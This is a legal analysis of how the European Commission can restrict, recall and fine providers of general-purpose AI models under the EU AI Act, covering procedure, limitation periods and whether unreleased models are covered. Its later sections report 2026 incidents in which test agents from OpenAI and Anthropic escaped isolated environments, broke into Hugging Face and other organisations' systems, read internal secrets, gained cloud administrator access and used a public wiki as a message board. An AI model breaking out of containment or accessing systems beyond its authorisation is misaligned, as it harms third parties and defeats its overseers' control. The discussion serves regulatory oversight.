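The American restrictions of June 2026 quickly cut off European customers' access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Euronews (2026) quoted Regnier as saying that such measures should not be discriminatory. A withdrawal under Article 93 would apply to the EU market rather than to particular nationalities. A provider could keep serving customers elsewhere, as long as those customers did not use the model in products for the EU.

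The Commission could also ask a provider to restrict a model rather than withdraw it fully. The provider might then have to limit access to selected users, as Anthropic had first done with both models, or remove certain versions or functions from the EU, as Cornelißen suggests.

#### A model inside thousands of products

If a provider shuts down an API, every product that depends on it for a function immediately loses that function. A customer-service tool might stop answering, or a hospital's dictation software might stop writing up notes. The companies that make these products may have done nothing wrong, and Article 93 gives them no right to be heard. This is a good reason for the Commission to give them time to switch models unless the danger is immediate. It has to assess whether a measure is "appropriate", and that assessment should include the harm to users of these products.

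Cornelißen considers a recall unlikely but advises software teams to prepare for one by making models switchable through a setting, listing the model's availability in the EU as a separate project risk, and trying out a second provider. Switching may still take months for a product that needs thorough testing. Once the main rules on high-risk systems apply, replacing the underlying model could also require a new conformity assessment, the formal check that a product meets the Act's requirements.

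Some companies run a copy of the model on their own machines. The Commission can address an Article 93 request only to the provider, which would then have to rely on its contracts to get the copies deleted or disabled. If a company refuses, the authority that supervises its AI system may be able to act against that system, but only on its own legal grounds.

#### Weights that anyone can download

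A provider can delete weights from its own website and ask repositories to do the same, but it cannot retrieve copies that people have already downloaded. Many open-source licences are irrevocable. Some users will also have renamed, compressed or fine-tuned the model, so the provider may not recognise their copies.

Fines under Article 101 require intent or negligence, and a provider shows neither by failing to do something impossible. The Commission would need to ask the provider for specific steps, such as taking down the files, no longer hosting the model itself and warning known users. It could then fine the provider for skipping those steps, but not because copies were still circulating.

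The Commission can wait for solid evidence before acting on a model behind an API, because it can still have the provider remove the model completely. But it has to act on a model with downloadable weights before or soon after release, when it knows least about the model. The pressure to use Article 5(3) may therefore be greatest for open-weight models, even though CCIA Europe is right that a measure might not work once the weights are public.

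### "Restrict, withdraw or even recall"

On 11 September 2026, the Commission first raised the possibility of a recall in connection with actual incidents. Asked at the daily press briefing about the incidents with OpenAI's agents, Regnier replied that it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". He said the Commission could evaluate models, demand that providers reduce risks and, "in extreme cases and where necessary", "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (AFP, quoted by Cornelißen).

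Regnier's phrase "extreme cases" is not in Article 93 and does not bind the Commission, but a provider could quote it in court if the Commission asked for a withdrawal in an ordinary case. He also slightly overstated the Commission's power, since the provider, not the Commission, would restrict or recall the model. Article 93(1)(c) can only remove a model from a market it has reached, but the Commission would not say at the time which versions of the models were available in the EU.

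The statement seems to have been a warning rather than an announced plan. In December the Commission said it had sent OpenAI and Anthropic only information requests, so it had not asked either company to take measures by then. No published report mentions such a request to any other provider, but the Commission does not have to announce these requests or its evaluations.

The open letter that Uuk summarises, from three policy organisations, also urged EU leaders to back the full range of steps after the information requests, from evaluations to removal from the market and fines. The Commission does not have to take these steps in order, but it could not yet have used Article 93(1)(b) against OpenAI or Anthropic because it had not evaluated either company's models under Article 92.

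## Fines and the procedure that leads to them

Under Article 101 of the Act, the Commission can fine a provider that ignores an information request, denies evaluators access to its model or refuses to withdraw the model. By 6 December 2026 the Commission had not announced a fine against any model provider, and no published report showed that it had opened fining proceedings.

### Four grounds for a fine

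Under Article 101(1), in the European Commission's consolidated text, the Commission may fine a provider that intentionally or negligently:

- infringed "the relevant provisions" of the Act;
- failed to comply with an information request under Article 91, or supplied incorrect, incomplete or misleading information;
- failed to take a measure that the Commission requested under Article 93;
- failed to give the Commission access to a model for an evaluation under Article 92.

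Infringing the Act is the broadest ground for a fine. It covers the basic duties, the duty to notify the Commission of a model with systemic risk, and the safety and security duties of Article 55. A provider can also fail to give access without refusing outright, because the Procedural Regulation forbids technical constraints that "materially impede" an evaluation. For example, a connection that cuts out after a few hundred prompts might count as a failure to give access.

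Article 101 applies only to providers. The Commission cannot use it against an authorised representative, a cloud company or an outside laboratory, even if one of them caused the failure.

The threshold for negligence in EU law is low. In *Deutsche Wohnen* (2023), a data protection case, the Court of Justice held that a company is at fault if it could not have been unaware that its conduct was unlawful, even if its management did not know about the conduct. A large developer that has published no training summary would struggle to show that it could have been unaware of its breach. The fault requirement protects providers more where the law is unclear. If a court decided that an efficient model trained with less than 10^25 operations had carried systemic risk, its provider could reply that, under the Commission's guidelines, it was not expected to notify the Commission.

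### How high a fine can go

The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million maximum applies to providers with a turnover below €500 million, and the smaller the provider, the larger the share of its turnover this amount represents.

| Worldwide turnover | 3% of turnover | Maximum fine | Maximum as a share of turnover |
|---|---|---|---|
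| €10 million | €300,000 | €15 million | 150% |
| €100 million | €3 million | €15 million | 15% |
| €500 million | €15 million | €15 million | 3% |
| €5 billion | €150 million | €150 million | 3% |

Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported revenue of about $403 billion for 2025, so its maximum fine would be about $12 billion. Christoph put the figure at more than €9 billion and noted that the EU's laws on online platforms and data protection cap fines at higher percentages, 6% and 4% respectively.

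Christoph also wrote that a provider that fails to answer a request or denies access risks a fine of at most 1% of turnover or €7.5 million. Article 101 has no such lower tier, so a provider that misleads the Commission about its model faces the same maximum fine as one that releases a dangerous model without testing it. The figures Christoph gave match a limit in Article 99, which covers fines concerning AI systems and applies that limit to misleading information supplied to national authorities.

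Small companies also face lower maximum fines under Article 99 than under Article 101. According to Sorena's *EU AI Act Enforcement*, the lower of the two limits in Article 99 applies to small and medium-sized businesses and start-ups. A start-up with €10 million in turnover would therefore risk at most €300,000 for an infringement in the 3% tier, but up to €15 million as a model provider under Article 101. Perhaps the legislators expected only large companies to build such models, although several small European developers have signed the Code. These companies must rely on the general rule that a fine must be proportionate, and a court would very likely annul or reduce a fine that exceeded a company's annual revenue.

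#### Whose turnover, and for which year

Article 101 refers to the turnover of "providers" without saying whether this means a single company or its whole corporate group. Article 99 uses the word "undertaking", which in EU competition law covers the whole economic unit. In *ILVA* (2025), the Court of Justice used that broader concept to set the maximum for GDPR fines, but the GDPR's preamble expressly refers to competition law. A provider could argue that the different wording of Article 101 was deliberate. The Commission probably has the stronger case for using group turnover, because otherwise a group could limit its maximum fine to €15 million by putting its models in a subsidiary with little revenue.

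The turnover must come from "the preceding financial year", which in competition law means the year before the Commission's decision. The timing of the decision matters for AI developers because their revenue grows fast. If the Commission fined a company in late 2028 for something it did in 2026, it would use the company's 2027 revenue. If that revenue had doubled every year, the maximum fine would be four times as high as for a decision in 2026.

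It is also unclear whether the ceiling applies to each infringement or to a whole decision. A provider that neglected its cybersecurity and then lied about it has arguably committed two infringements. In merger cases, the EU courts have accepted separate fines for closely related breaches by the same company.

### What determines the amount

These figures are maximums, and the Commission rarely imposes fines close to the limit under comparable laws. In April 2025 it fined Meta €200 million under the Digital Markets Act, which allows fines of up to 10% of worldwide turnover. Meta's revenue in the previous year was about $165 billion, so the fine was less than 2% of the maximum.

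When setting a fine, the Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement and the principles of proportionality and appropriateness. Article 101 also requires fines to be effective and dissuasive, which is an argument against a token fine for a company with tens of billions in revenue.

The Commission must also take account of commitments the provider made under Article 93(3) or in a code of practice. In its guidelines, the European Commission (2025) says more cautiously that it "may" do so for commitments the provider has implemented. On the Commission's reading, a company that signs the Code of Practice and then neglects it can't expect a lower fine. Signing might even count against the company, which would struggle to argue that it did not know what was required.

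The guidelines contain two other reasons for leniency. The Commission promised "particular consideration" to companies that had not placed a model with systemic risk on the market before August 2025. It also plans to take into account that outside model evaluation is a young field with inconsistent methods. The Commission did not mention fines in either case, but a provider could cite both points when arguing about gravity or negligence.

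The Commission does not appear to have published a method for calculating a fine from these factors. In competition cases, it starts with a percentage of the sales that the infringement affected and multiplies this by the number of years the infringement lasted. That method would be difficult to apply to a missing risk assessment, which may not have affected any particular sales.

### Opening proceedings

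Article 5(1) of the Procedural Regulation lets the Commission open proceedings over any conduct listed in Article 101 of the AI Act. Under Article 5(2), it can request information, evaluate a model and request measures before opening proceedings. The regulation sets no standard of suspicion for opening proceedings and no deadline for finishing them.

Opening proceedings restarts the limitation period and, on a literal reading, ends the Commission's power to order interim measures. It doesn't mean the Commission has found an infringement.

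The proceedings that the Commission is preparing against OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Stanciuc, would apparently be its first.

A fine would probably take much longer. Christoph considers the Digital Services Act the closest precedent and notes that the Commission opened its first case, against X, within months of the rules taking effect but fined nobody in the first year. It opened that case in December 2023, sent preliminary findings in July 2024 and fined X €120 million in December 2025. At the same pace, a case opened in January 2027 would lead to a fine around the end of 2028.

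### Preliminary findings and the provider's reply

Suppose a provider tells the Commission in writing on 15 September 2026 that an outside laboratory tested its model before release. The laboratory later tells the AI Office that no such test took place, and the Commission opens proceedings over misleading information.

Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and give it an opportunity to be heard. Under Article 7 of the Commission's Procedural Regulation, the provider has at least 21 days to reply in writing, starting on the next working day after the findings arrive. The Commission may ignore anything that arrives late.

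Digital Watch reported that the March 2026 draft set a minimum of 14 days. That is about the same as the ten working days that Article 94 already guarantees providers before the Commission takes a measure against them. The final text gives them one more week, which is still short for a dispute about how a company trained and tested a model over two years.

The reply may not exceed 50 pages of at most 4,700 characters each, or 235,000 characters in total, which is nearly 40,000 words in English. Annexes don't count toward the limit if they serve purely as evidence and are proportionate in number and length. In the invented case, the provider could attach its contract with the laboratory and the test results, if they exist, but could not move 30 pages of legal argument into an annex.

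A provider may reply in any official EU language. It must translate supporting documents from other languages, which will take a Chinese developer considerable time if its internal records are in Chinese. The reply must be correct, complete and not misleading, so a provider that repeated its false claim about the laboratory could make its position worse.

The regulation does not mention an oral hearing. Companies accused in competition cases can request one, led by a hearing officer. Providers of general-purpose AI models make their case in writing, although the Commission can agree to a meeting.

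### Who may see the evidence

The provider can ask to see the Commission's file only after receiving the preliminary findings. Under Article 8 of the regulation, it then gets every document that the findings mention, with other parties' business secrets removed. If the evidence includes a letter from a laboratory, for example, the provider's copy may leave out the names of the laboratory's other customers and the prices they were charged.

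Only a limited number of outside lawyers, economists and technical experts may see the unredacted file. The provider must give the Commission their names in advance, and none may be an employee of the provider. They may not tell the provider what the confidential documents contain. The Commission can let them read the file electronically or require them to come to its premises.

If an adviser takes a job with the provider or a competitor during the investigation or in the three years after it, both the adviser and the provider must promptly inform the Commission. The adviser must also give assurances that they no longer have access to the confidential documents and will continue to keep them secret.

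These rules protect rival developers, whose documents may also be in the file, but they make a technical defence harder. The people who understand the model best usually work for the provider, and they can't see all the evidence. The outside experts have a week to ask the Commission for a version of a document that they may show to the provider, or for more advisers to have access. That is little time to discover that they can't interpret some test results without the engineers who ran the tests. The Commission may grant these requests only in exceptional cases, if the provider could not otherwise defend itself properly.

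Neither the provider nor its outside advisers have a right to see internal documents or correspondence of the Commission, the AI Board, the scientific panel and national authorities, so a provider may never learn what the panel's members said to each other about its model. The Commission can still disclose whatever it needs to prove an infringement. In exceptional circumstances, it can also withhold other documents from the outside advisers if disclosure would harm the company that supplied them more than it would help the defence.

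#### Keeping secrets out of the file

Article 9 sets out how other companies protect their secrets. The Commission may require the laboratory to mark confidential information, justify each document's markings and supply a redacted version. If the laboratory doesn't comply, the Commission may treat the information as not confidential.

The Commission can also reject a claim of confidentiality, or decide that an overriding interest justifies disclosure. It must then give the provider a week to object. If the provider objects, the Commission can still disclose the information through a reasoned decision, but it must wait at least a week after notifying the provider of that decision, which leaves just enough time to ask a court for an urgent order.

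### Closing the case or imposing a fine

If the Commission finds no grounds for a fine, it must close the proceedings by a formal decision. It can reopen them later, so closure gives the provider only limited certainty. The draft would have allowed reopening "at any time", according to PPC Land, but the final text omits those words.

If the Commission imposes a fine, Article 101 requires it to inform the AI Board "as appropriate". Unlike the Digital Services Act, which requires publication, the article has no rule on publishing the decision. The Commission is very unlikely to keep its first fine under the AI Act secret, but it could publish much less of its reasoning than other providers would like.

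The provider has about two months to challenge the decision before the General Court, the lower of the two EU courts. It can then appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law. The judges can annul the Commission's finding that the provider broke the Act, but they usually leave the Commission some room for complex technical assessments. They have more freedom over the amount, because Article 101(5) gives them "unlimited jurisdiction" to cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

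Courts have rarely increased fines in competition cases, but the risk is a reason for a provider to think before challenging a small fine. A court challenge doesn't suspend the duty to pay. Companies that appeal competition fines usually pay provisionally or give the Commission a bank guarantee.

### Five years, with a limit of ten

Under Article 10 of the Procedural Regulation, the Commission has five years from the day of the conduct to impose a fine. For the false statement of 15 September 2026, the period would run out in September 2031.

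Any step the Commission takes to investigate the conduct starts a new five-year period. The regulation lists these steps as information requests, requests for access to a model, invitations to a structured dialogue and the opening of proceedings. If the Commission asked the provider about the laboratory on 1 March 2030, it would have until March 2035. Further requests could extend the period, but not beyond September 2036, because the Commission must act within ten years in total. Time a case spends before the Court does not count towards either limit.

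If an infringement continues, the five-year time limit begins only when it ends. The limit therefore does not yet protect a company that should have published a training summary in 2025 and still hasn't. After a fining decision becomes final, the Commission has another five years to collect the money, and new enforcement steps can also restart that period.

*EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) describes a separate draft from October with the same ten-year limit. Under that draft, six kinds of investigative step would restart the period.

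### Can the Commission impose daily penalties?

Under the Digital Services Act, periodic penalty payments can reach 5% of average daily turnover for each day a company fails to comply. At the maximum rate, a company would pay 3% of its annual turnover after 219 days. Such payments would be useful against a provider that paid its fine and still refused to open its model to evaluators.

The AI Act mentions periodic penalty payments once, in Article 101, which sets out what the Commission must consider when fixing the amount of "the fine or periodic penalty payment". The Procedural Regulation refers to them several times in its rules on limitation periods. The Commission could argue that the legislators must have meant these words to have some effect, and that courts should interpret the Act so that its powers work in practice.

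The case against a power to impose periodic penalty payments is much stronger than the case for it. The opening sentence of Article 101(1) allows the Commission to impose only fines. The Court of Justice held in *Könecke* (1984) that even a non-criminal penalty needs "a clear and unambiguous legal basis". Other EU laws set a rate and conditions for periodic penalty payments, but the legislators did not use them as models here. The mention of such payments later in Article 101(1) looks like something the drafters copied from one of those laws. An implementing regulation can't fill the gap, and this one isn't written to do so, since its basic rule on limitation periods covers only fines.

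The Commission has a slower substitute for a penalty that grows daily. If a provider ignores a request, the Commission can fine it, send a new request with a new deadline, and fine it again. Each fine would need its own preliminary findings and at least 21 days for a reply, so the provider would face occasional large fines.

### The eight days before 10 August

The European Commission announced that enforcement had started on 2 August 2026, but the Procedural Regulation entered into force only on 10 August. For the eight days in between, the Commission had the power to fine providers, but the procedural rules for using that power were not yet in force. The Commission had planned to adopt the regulation in the second quarter of the year but did not do so until 20 July.

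A provider could argue that fines were not available until 10 August. Under Article 101(6), the Commission "shall" adopt rules with procedural safeguards, which suggests that the legislators wanted the safeguards in place before anyone faced a fine. On this view, the Commission could not fine a provider for conduct on 5 August.

The Commission would reply that the Act sets the date on which Article 101 applies and does not make it depend on an implementing regulation. By 5 August, providers could read in the Act what conduct was punishable and how high the fine could be. The missing rules concerned how the Commission would later conduct a case, and a provider accused today benefits from all of them. This reply seems right. The earlier argument would be stronger if the Commission had tried to complete a fining case in those eight days, which was never realistic.

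The delay had no known practical effect, because the Commission sent its first information requests only in late August.

### Conduct between August 2025 and August 2026

It is less clear whether the Commission can fine a provider for conduct during the year when Chapter V applied but Article 101 did not yet apply.

One argument for fining providers over conduct before August 2026 is that their duties were already law from 2 August 2025. The European Commission wrote in its guidelines that the lack of enforcement in the first year "does not put into question the applicability of the obligations". Providers also knew from the published Act that fines would follow. The Procedural Regulation lets the Commission go back five years and makes no exception for this earlier conduct.

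The Commission could also cite *ThyssenKrupp Nirosta* (2011), in which the Court of Justice let it use newer procedural powers to fine a steel producer for conduct in the 1990s.

However, that company's conduct was already punishable by a fine at the time, under the former treaty on coal and steel. Between August 2025 and August 2026, no fine existed for breaches of Chapter V, even though providers could know that one was coming. Article 49 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights prohibits a heavier penalty than the one that applied when the offence was committed. Article 49 refers to criminal offences, but in *Dansk Rørindustri* (2005) the Court held that the Commission must respect the ban on retroactive penalties when it fines companies under competition law.

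The Commission's guidelines say that from 2 August 2026 it will enforce the rules with fines against providers "who are not fully compliant on that date". This wording also suggests that the Commission will not fine a provider for earlier breaches corrected by then, although the guidelines do not guarantee this.

Signatories of the Code can also cite the European Commission's promise of good-faith treatment in the first year. A signatory that relied on this promise could claim that a fine for implementing the Code slowly would violate its legitimate expectations. The promise would do little to help a company that had deliberately concealed a problem.

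The Commission probably cannot fine a provider for an infringement that ended before 2 August 2026. For example, under the guidelines, companies already training a model with systemic risk that they planned to release were expected to notify the Commission by mid-August 2025. A company that did so only in October 2025 broke the law for about two months, but the law provided no fine for that at the time.

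Most serious infringements do not end before Article 101 starts to apply on 2 August 2026. If a company still had no copyright policy on that date, the Commission can fine it for the period from then on. The remaining dispute is whether the earlier months can increase the fine by counting towards the infringement's duration. The safer course would be to leave them out of the calculation and use events from the first year only as evidence, for instance that the provider had long known about the problem. The Commission can certainly ask for documents from that year, because an information request is not a penalty.

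A single event is harder to classify. If a provider failed to report a serious incident in May 2026, the Commission could say that the failure continued until the report arrived. If the provider released a model in March without assessing its risks, the Commission would have to show that the duty to assess them continued after release. It would have a strong argument, because Article 55 covers risks from a model's use as well as from its development.

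The doubt could affect the first fining case. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, so the break-in happened before the Commission could impose fines. The Commission would have a firmer basis for a fine if it could show that a failure behind the incident, such as an inadequate risk assessment, continued into August, or that OpenAI gave misleading answers to the Commission's later questions.

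## Unreleased models and the agent incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents they were testing had broken into other organisations' computer systems. The Commission has questioned both companies. However, it supervises models on the EU market, and in OpenAI's case much of the activity came from a model kept for internal research. How far the Commission can act therefore depends on what the AI Act requires before a model is released.

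### What the Act covers before release

The Act's definition of a provider requires placing a model on the market, and its definition of a general-purpose AI model in Article 3(63) excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. The Chinese legal commentator Zhang Ying concludes from these definitions, in Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), that the duties on documentation, testing, security and incident reports all depend on a model being on the market. Zhang regards this as a loophole that legislators created by regulating finished models.

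Article 2(8) more directly exempts from the Act "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before its provider places it on the market or puts it into service. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, interprets this exemption as covering experiments, pre-training and the later training that improves a base model.

Recital 111, reproduced in the law firm Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V*, suggests why legislators focused on release. They thought people might better understand a model's full capabilities once it was on the market or in use. That view fits a chatbot better than an agent that can do harm while it is still being tested.

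Other parts of the law do apply before release. The duty to notify the Commission of a model with systemic risk can arise before training starts. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) describes model providers' information duties as staged disclosure during development and deployment. Article 55 extends to risks from a model's development, and recital 114 calls for evaluations "in particular prior to its first placing on the market". Under the Commission's guidelines, a model's lifecycle begins with its large pre-training run.

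Signatories of the Code of Practice go further by promising to assess systemic risks along the entire lifecycle and to continue developing a model only if they judge the risks acceptable, as the legal commentary *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) points out. Their reports to the AI Office must also describe any use of the model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models.

These provisions are consistent if a model's release determines whether the Act covers it, and the duties then also apply to its earlier development. Recital 97 supports this reading, because the exclusion for research does not affect a developer's duty to comply if the model later reaches the market. A company that releases a model in October must have assessed its risks in the spring, and the Commission can request the records from that period in November. Most of these duties never begin if the company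 never releases the model.

It is less clear how the notification duty applies to unreleased models, because notification is due before release. The guidelines address companies that plan to release the model, so a developer that intends to keep a model in-house can argue that it has nothing to notify, though it would have to notify the Commission if it later decided to release the model. A start-up training its first large model might also argue that it is not yet a provider, but the legislators clearly wanted notifications before the end of training.

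### Models that stay inside the company

Developers often use their best models for months before anyone else can. Pistillo notes that GPT-4 was available inside OpenAI for six months before its public release. Pistillo also cites a May 2026 METR report that put the best internal models about two months ahead of public ones on average. Google has used AlphaEvolve, a coding agent built on its Gemini models, to improve its data centres, chip design and model training.

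Under Recital 97, the duties for models do not apply when a company uses its own model for "purely internal processes" that are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. This implies that some internal uses do bring a model under the Act. Using an unreleased model to summarise staff meetings probably does not, but using it to screen job applicants affects their rights. A model that filters what customers may ask a commercial chatbot is arguably essential to a product.

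The Commission seems to take this view. Its guidelines list use for internal processes as an example of placing a model on the market, as the law firm Freshfields notes.

The exception in recital 97 may not apply to the most capable models, because the legislators added in the next sentence that models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations". A developer could reply that the "relevant" obligations are only those Chapter V already imposes, which begin at release. It could also rely on the rule that a recital can help interpret an article but cannot override it.

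Pistillo considers the question open but finds one argument for coverage more persuasive than the rest. For staff to use a model, it needs an interface, tools and permissions, which make it part of an AI system. Article 3(11) defines "putting into service" to include supplying a system for the provider's own use in the EU. Under recital 97, a model that its provider has built into its own system counts as placed on the market once that system is in service. An unreleased model that powers an internal coding assistant would then be covered as soon as the company's staff in Dublin or Paris started using it.

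The argument that the Act covers internal use of models is weakened by Article 2(1)(a), which sets the Act's scope and mentions putting *systems* into service but only placing *models* on the market. A developer would argue that the legislators left out internal use of models on purpose. Pistillo answers that the result would be odd, because the Act would cover an internal system built on a narrow model but not one built on a far more capable model. But California's SB 53 expressly requires large developers to manage catastrophic risks from internal use of their models, and the EU Act has no equally clear provision.

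If only staff in San Francisco use the system, the provider has not put it into service "in the Union". The Act also covers foreign systems whose output people use in the EU, but that rule refers to systems, not models.

#### The exemption for scientific research

Article 2(6) exempts models that a company has developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Pistillo reads the exemption narrowly, so a model would not qualify just because the company calls it a research model. He compares the exemption with REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, which separates scientific research from product-oriented research by scale and purpose. Under REACH, scientific research takes place in controlled conditions and in small quantities.

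By analogy, the exemption would cover a small model that researchers train to deceive so that they can study deception, but not a large model that a company builds to improve its future products. The comparison is only suggestive, since no court has applied REACH to AI, but the words "sole purpose" in Article 2(6) support the same conclusion.

### Can the Commission evaluate a model before release?

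The Next Web reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can "demand to evaluate models before regional release", and concluded that American developers face demands for pre-release review from two governments.

The Act gives the Commission no general power of this kind. Article 92 allows evaluations of general-purpose AI models, and Article 3(63) excludes most unreleased models from that category. A developer does not need the Commission's approval to release a model, and notifying the Commission does not start a waiting period. A developer can still agree to have its model tested before release.

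The claim is partly right in some cases:

| Model | Can the Commission demand access under Article 92? |
|---|---|
| New model in training, not yet in use by staff | Almost certainly not |
| New model that staff in the EU use for ordinary work | Disputed |
| Model on sale only outside the EU | Probably not, unless products containing it reach the EU |
| Unreleased version of a model already on the EU market | Probably, if both versions come from the same pre-training run |
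| Model on the EU market | Yes, if one of the two grounds for an evaluation exists |

The fourth case could matter a good deal because the guidelines treat everything from one pre-training run as the same model. The Commission could therefore argue that it may test a new version before its release. Developers that favour this reading when it gives them until August 2027 to comply would find it hard to reject here.

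The Commission has more freedom to ask questions under Article 91. OpenAI and Anthropic already provide other models in the EU, and a company's failure to contain one model is some evidence of how carefully it handles the rest. The Commission can therefore justify questions about an unreleased model without first proving that the Act covers it. A laboratory with nothing on the EU market could decline to answer.

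### The two disclosures

OpenAI disclosed that its models had left a test environment during internal cybersecurity evaluations and entered Hugging Face's systems. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during tests.

In its technical report of 26 August, OpenAI attributed much of the activity in the Hugging Face incident to a "highly capable, internal-only research model" and the rest to GPT-5.6 Sol. It described the tests as routine and said it had switched off certain safeguards to measure the models' true capabilities.

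Sabin (2026) reported in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that OpenAI failed to act on several signs in the weeks before the Hugging Face breach. According to *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), an internal team noticed in late May that models under test were reaching the open internet. A monitoring tool raised another alert on 27 June, but the staff on call decided that the evaluation did not need to stop. OpenAI accepted that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

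These warnings matter for enforcement because Article 55 does not require providers to guarantee that nothing will go wrong. A provider that could not have foreseen an escape may have assessed its risks adequately. That is harder to argue for a company whose staff had seen models escape six weeks earlier.

### What the Commission asked

Officials said on 31 July that both companies had told the Commission about the incidents before making them public, according to Foo's Reuters report, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The officials expected more information and had not decided whether to follow up "more formally". They could not have done so that day because the Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August.

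According to Constantin, Virkkunen told the scientific panel on 9 October that the August letters, the first requests to the most advanced developers, already covered security, including whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

On 5 September, OpenAI confirmed another incident, in which its agents had used a wiki in the Austrian city of Graz as a message board. Two days later, the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report, according to Cornelißen.

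According to the European Commission, the panel held a special meeting on 9 October to discuss incidents in which developers lost control of models, the difficulty of monitoring models, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI. The experts warned that leading laboratories were investing in ever more powerful models without adequate security and safety practices, and that many incidents might go unreported.

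The information requests that Euronews reported on 14 October came after both companies had volunteered documents about the summer's incidents. According to Bot Mutiny, the AI Office considered those documents insufficient.

In November, the Commission asked both companies for more. According to Uuk, it wanted to know:

- how many incidents had happened;
- where they had affected the EU;
- how each company had since changed its risk assessment, security and safety practices;
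- whether new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor, as some reports suggest.

The question about effects in the EU matters most for the legal dispute, because the Commission's public argument for its authority relies on such effects. The question about changed practices is relevant to whether the companies' earlier practices were adequate under Article 55. It may also affect the size of a fine, since a company that corrected its mistakes quickly can argue that the infringement was short.

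### Does the Act cover models that escape from a test?

Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". The best textual support for his view is Article 2(8), which expressly excludes testing before release and does not limit the exclusion to tests that go as planned.

The exclusion ends when a company puts a system into service, so the Commission might argue that an agent operating on the open internet has been put into service. Scannell called this "a bit of a stretch". The text supports him, because it defines putting into service as supplying a system for its intended purpose, and OpenAI did not intend its agents to enter another company's servers.

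An exception in Article 2(8) looks more promising for the Commission because it keeps "testing in real world conditions" under the Act. But Article 3(57) defines this as testing an AI system outside a laboratory or simulated environment to gather data and check that the system conforms to the rules. OpenAI planned its test inside an isolated environment, and the legislators probably did not mean the exception to cover a laboratory test that failed.

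An unnamed Commission official took the opposing view, telling Euronews "We won't enforce in the testing phase" but arguing that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. According to Bot Mutiny, the Commission compares such an escape to a virus escaping from a laboratory. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the incident also affected customers in the EU.

The comparison is a good argument for such a rule, but it does not show that the Act contains one. Article 3(65) includes effects on the EU market in its definition of systemic risk. Those effects help determine whether a risk is systemic, not whether the Act covers the model.

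The Commission can find stronger support in recital 115, under which a provider should report when "the development or use of the model causes a serious incident". Development mostly happens before release, so the legislators evidently expected some of the duties to apply before release. Scannell's side would answer that a released model is also developed further, and that the recital may refer only to that later development.

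The Commission has a simpler argument about GPT-5.6 Sol. If that model was already on the EU market when the tests ran, the tests did not take place "prior to" its release, and Article 2(8) did not exclude them. The research model is the harder case, and the only one Constantin raised doubts about. The Commission could still bring it under the Act by showing that it came from the same pre-training run as a released model, or that OpenAI's staff in the EU were already using it for ordinary work.

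Scannell has the stronger argument about the research model alone, but the Commission may not need to refute it. Stanciuc reported that people familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Commission could direct such a case at OpenAI's conduct as the provider of the models it sells.

The Commission could also rely on the duty to protect released models and the hardware they run on. During the incident, the agents read 956 stored secrets inside OpenAI and gained administrator access to part of its cloud infrastructure, according to Constantin. If the agents could have accessed the weights of released models, the Commission could argue that OpenAI's cybersecurity was inadequate under Article 55. It could make this argument even if the Act did not cover the model that got in.

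Much less is public about the models in Anthropic's tests. The same two questions apply to them, namely whether each model was on the EU market at the time and whether the access affected anyone in the EU. Stanciuc reported that the Commission was trying to find out whether the breaches had hit organisations based in the EU.

### Reporting serious incidents

The Commission has published a template for the serious-incident reports that Article 55 requires "without undue delay". The template makes clear that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

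The Code of Practice turns "undue delay" into fixed deadlines, which run from the day the company becomes aware that its model was involved.

| What the model's involvement led to | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

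The first report can be brief. The signatory must then send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that. A company that has not signed the Code only has to report without undue delay, but the Commission would probably judge it by these deadlines too. OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed the Code.

#### Hugging Face and Anthropic's tests

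The five-day limit is the obvious one to apply to the Hugging Face incident. According to Constantin, the agents ran code on 41 of the platform's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) argues that OpenAI had to report the incident under the Act. OpenAI did inform the AI Office, and Anthropic informed the Commission before its own disclosure.

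It is unclear whether either company met the five-day limit. The Commission does not appear to have said when each company informed it, or whether the first contact was a formal report or a briefing. Telling the Commission before the public is a good sign, but a company could have done that and still waited weeks to tell the Commission.

#### The Graz wiki

OpenAI filed a formal report on the Graz wiki, but Regnier would not say when it had arrived. Cornelißen notes that OpenAI's leadership had reportedly known about the incident for weeks before the company confirmed it publicly. If OpenAI filed the report only around 5 September, the report may have been late.

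OpenAI may not have had to report the incident. Leaving messages on somebody else's wiki is a nuisance, but it does not clearly fall into any of the Code's four categories, so OpenAI may have reported it as a precaution. Regnier said that incident reports are "not just a tick-box" and must set out precise measures, which suggests that the Commission will look at their content as well as their timing.

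#### RubyGems

In the third case, researchers revealed on 11 September that in May OpenAI's agents had attacked RubyGems, a repository of software packages for the Ruby programming language. According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, a Commission spokesperson confirmed that the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but said the company had not filed a formal report.

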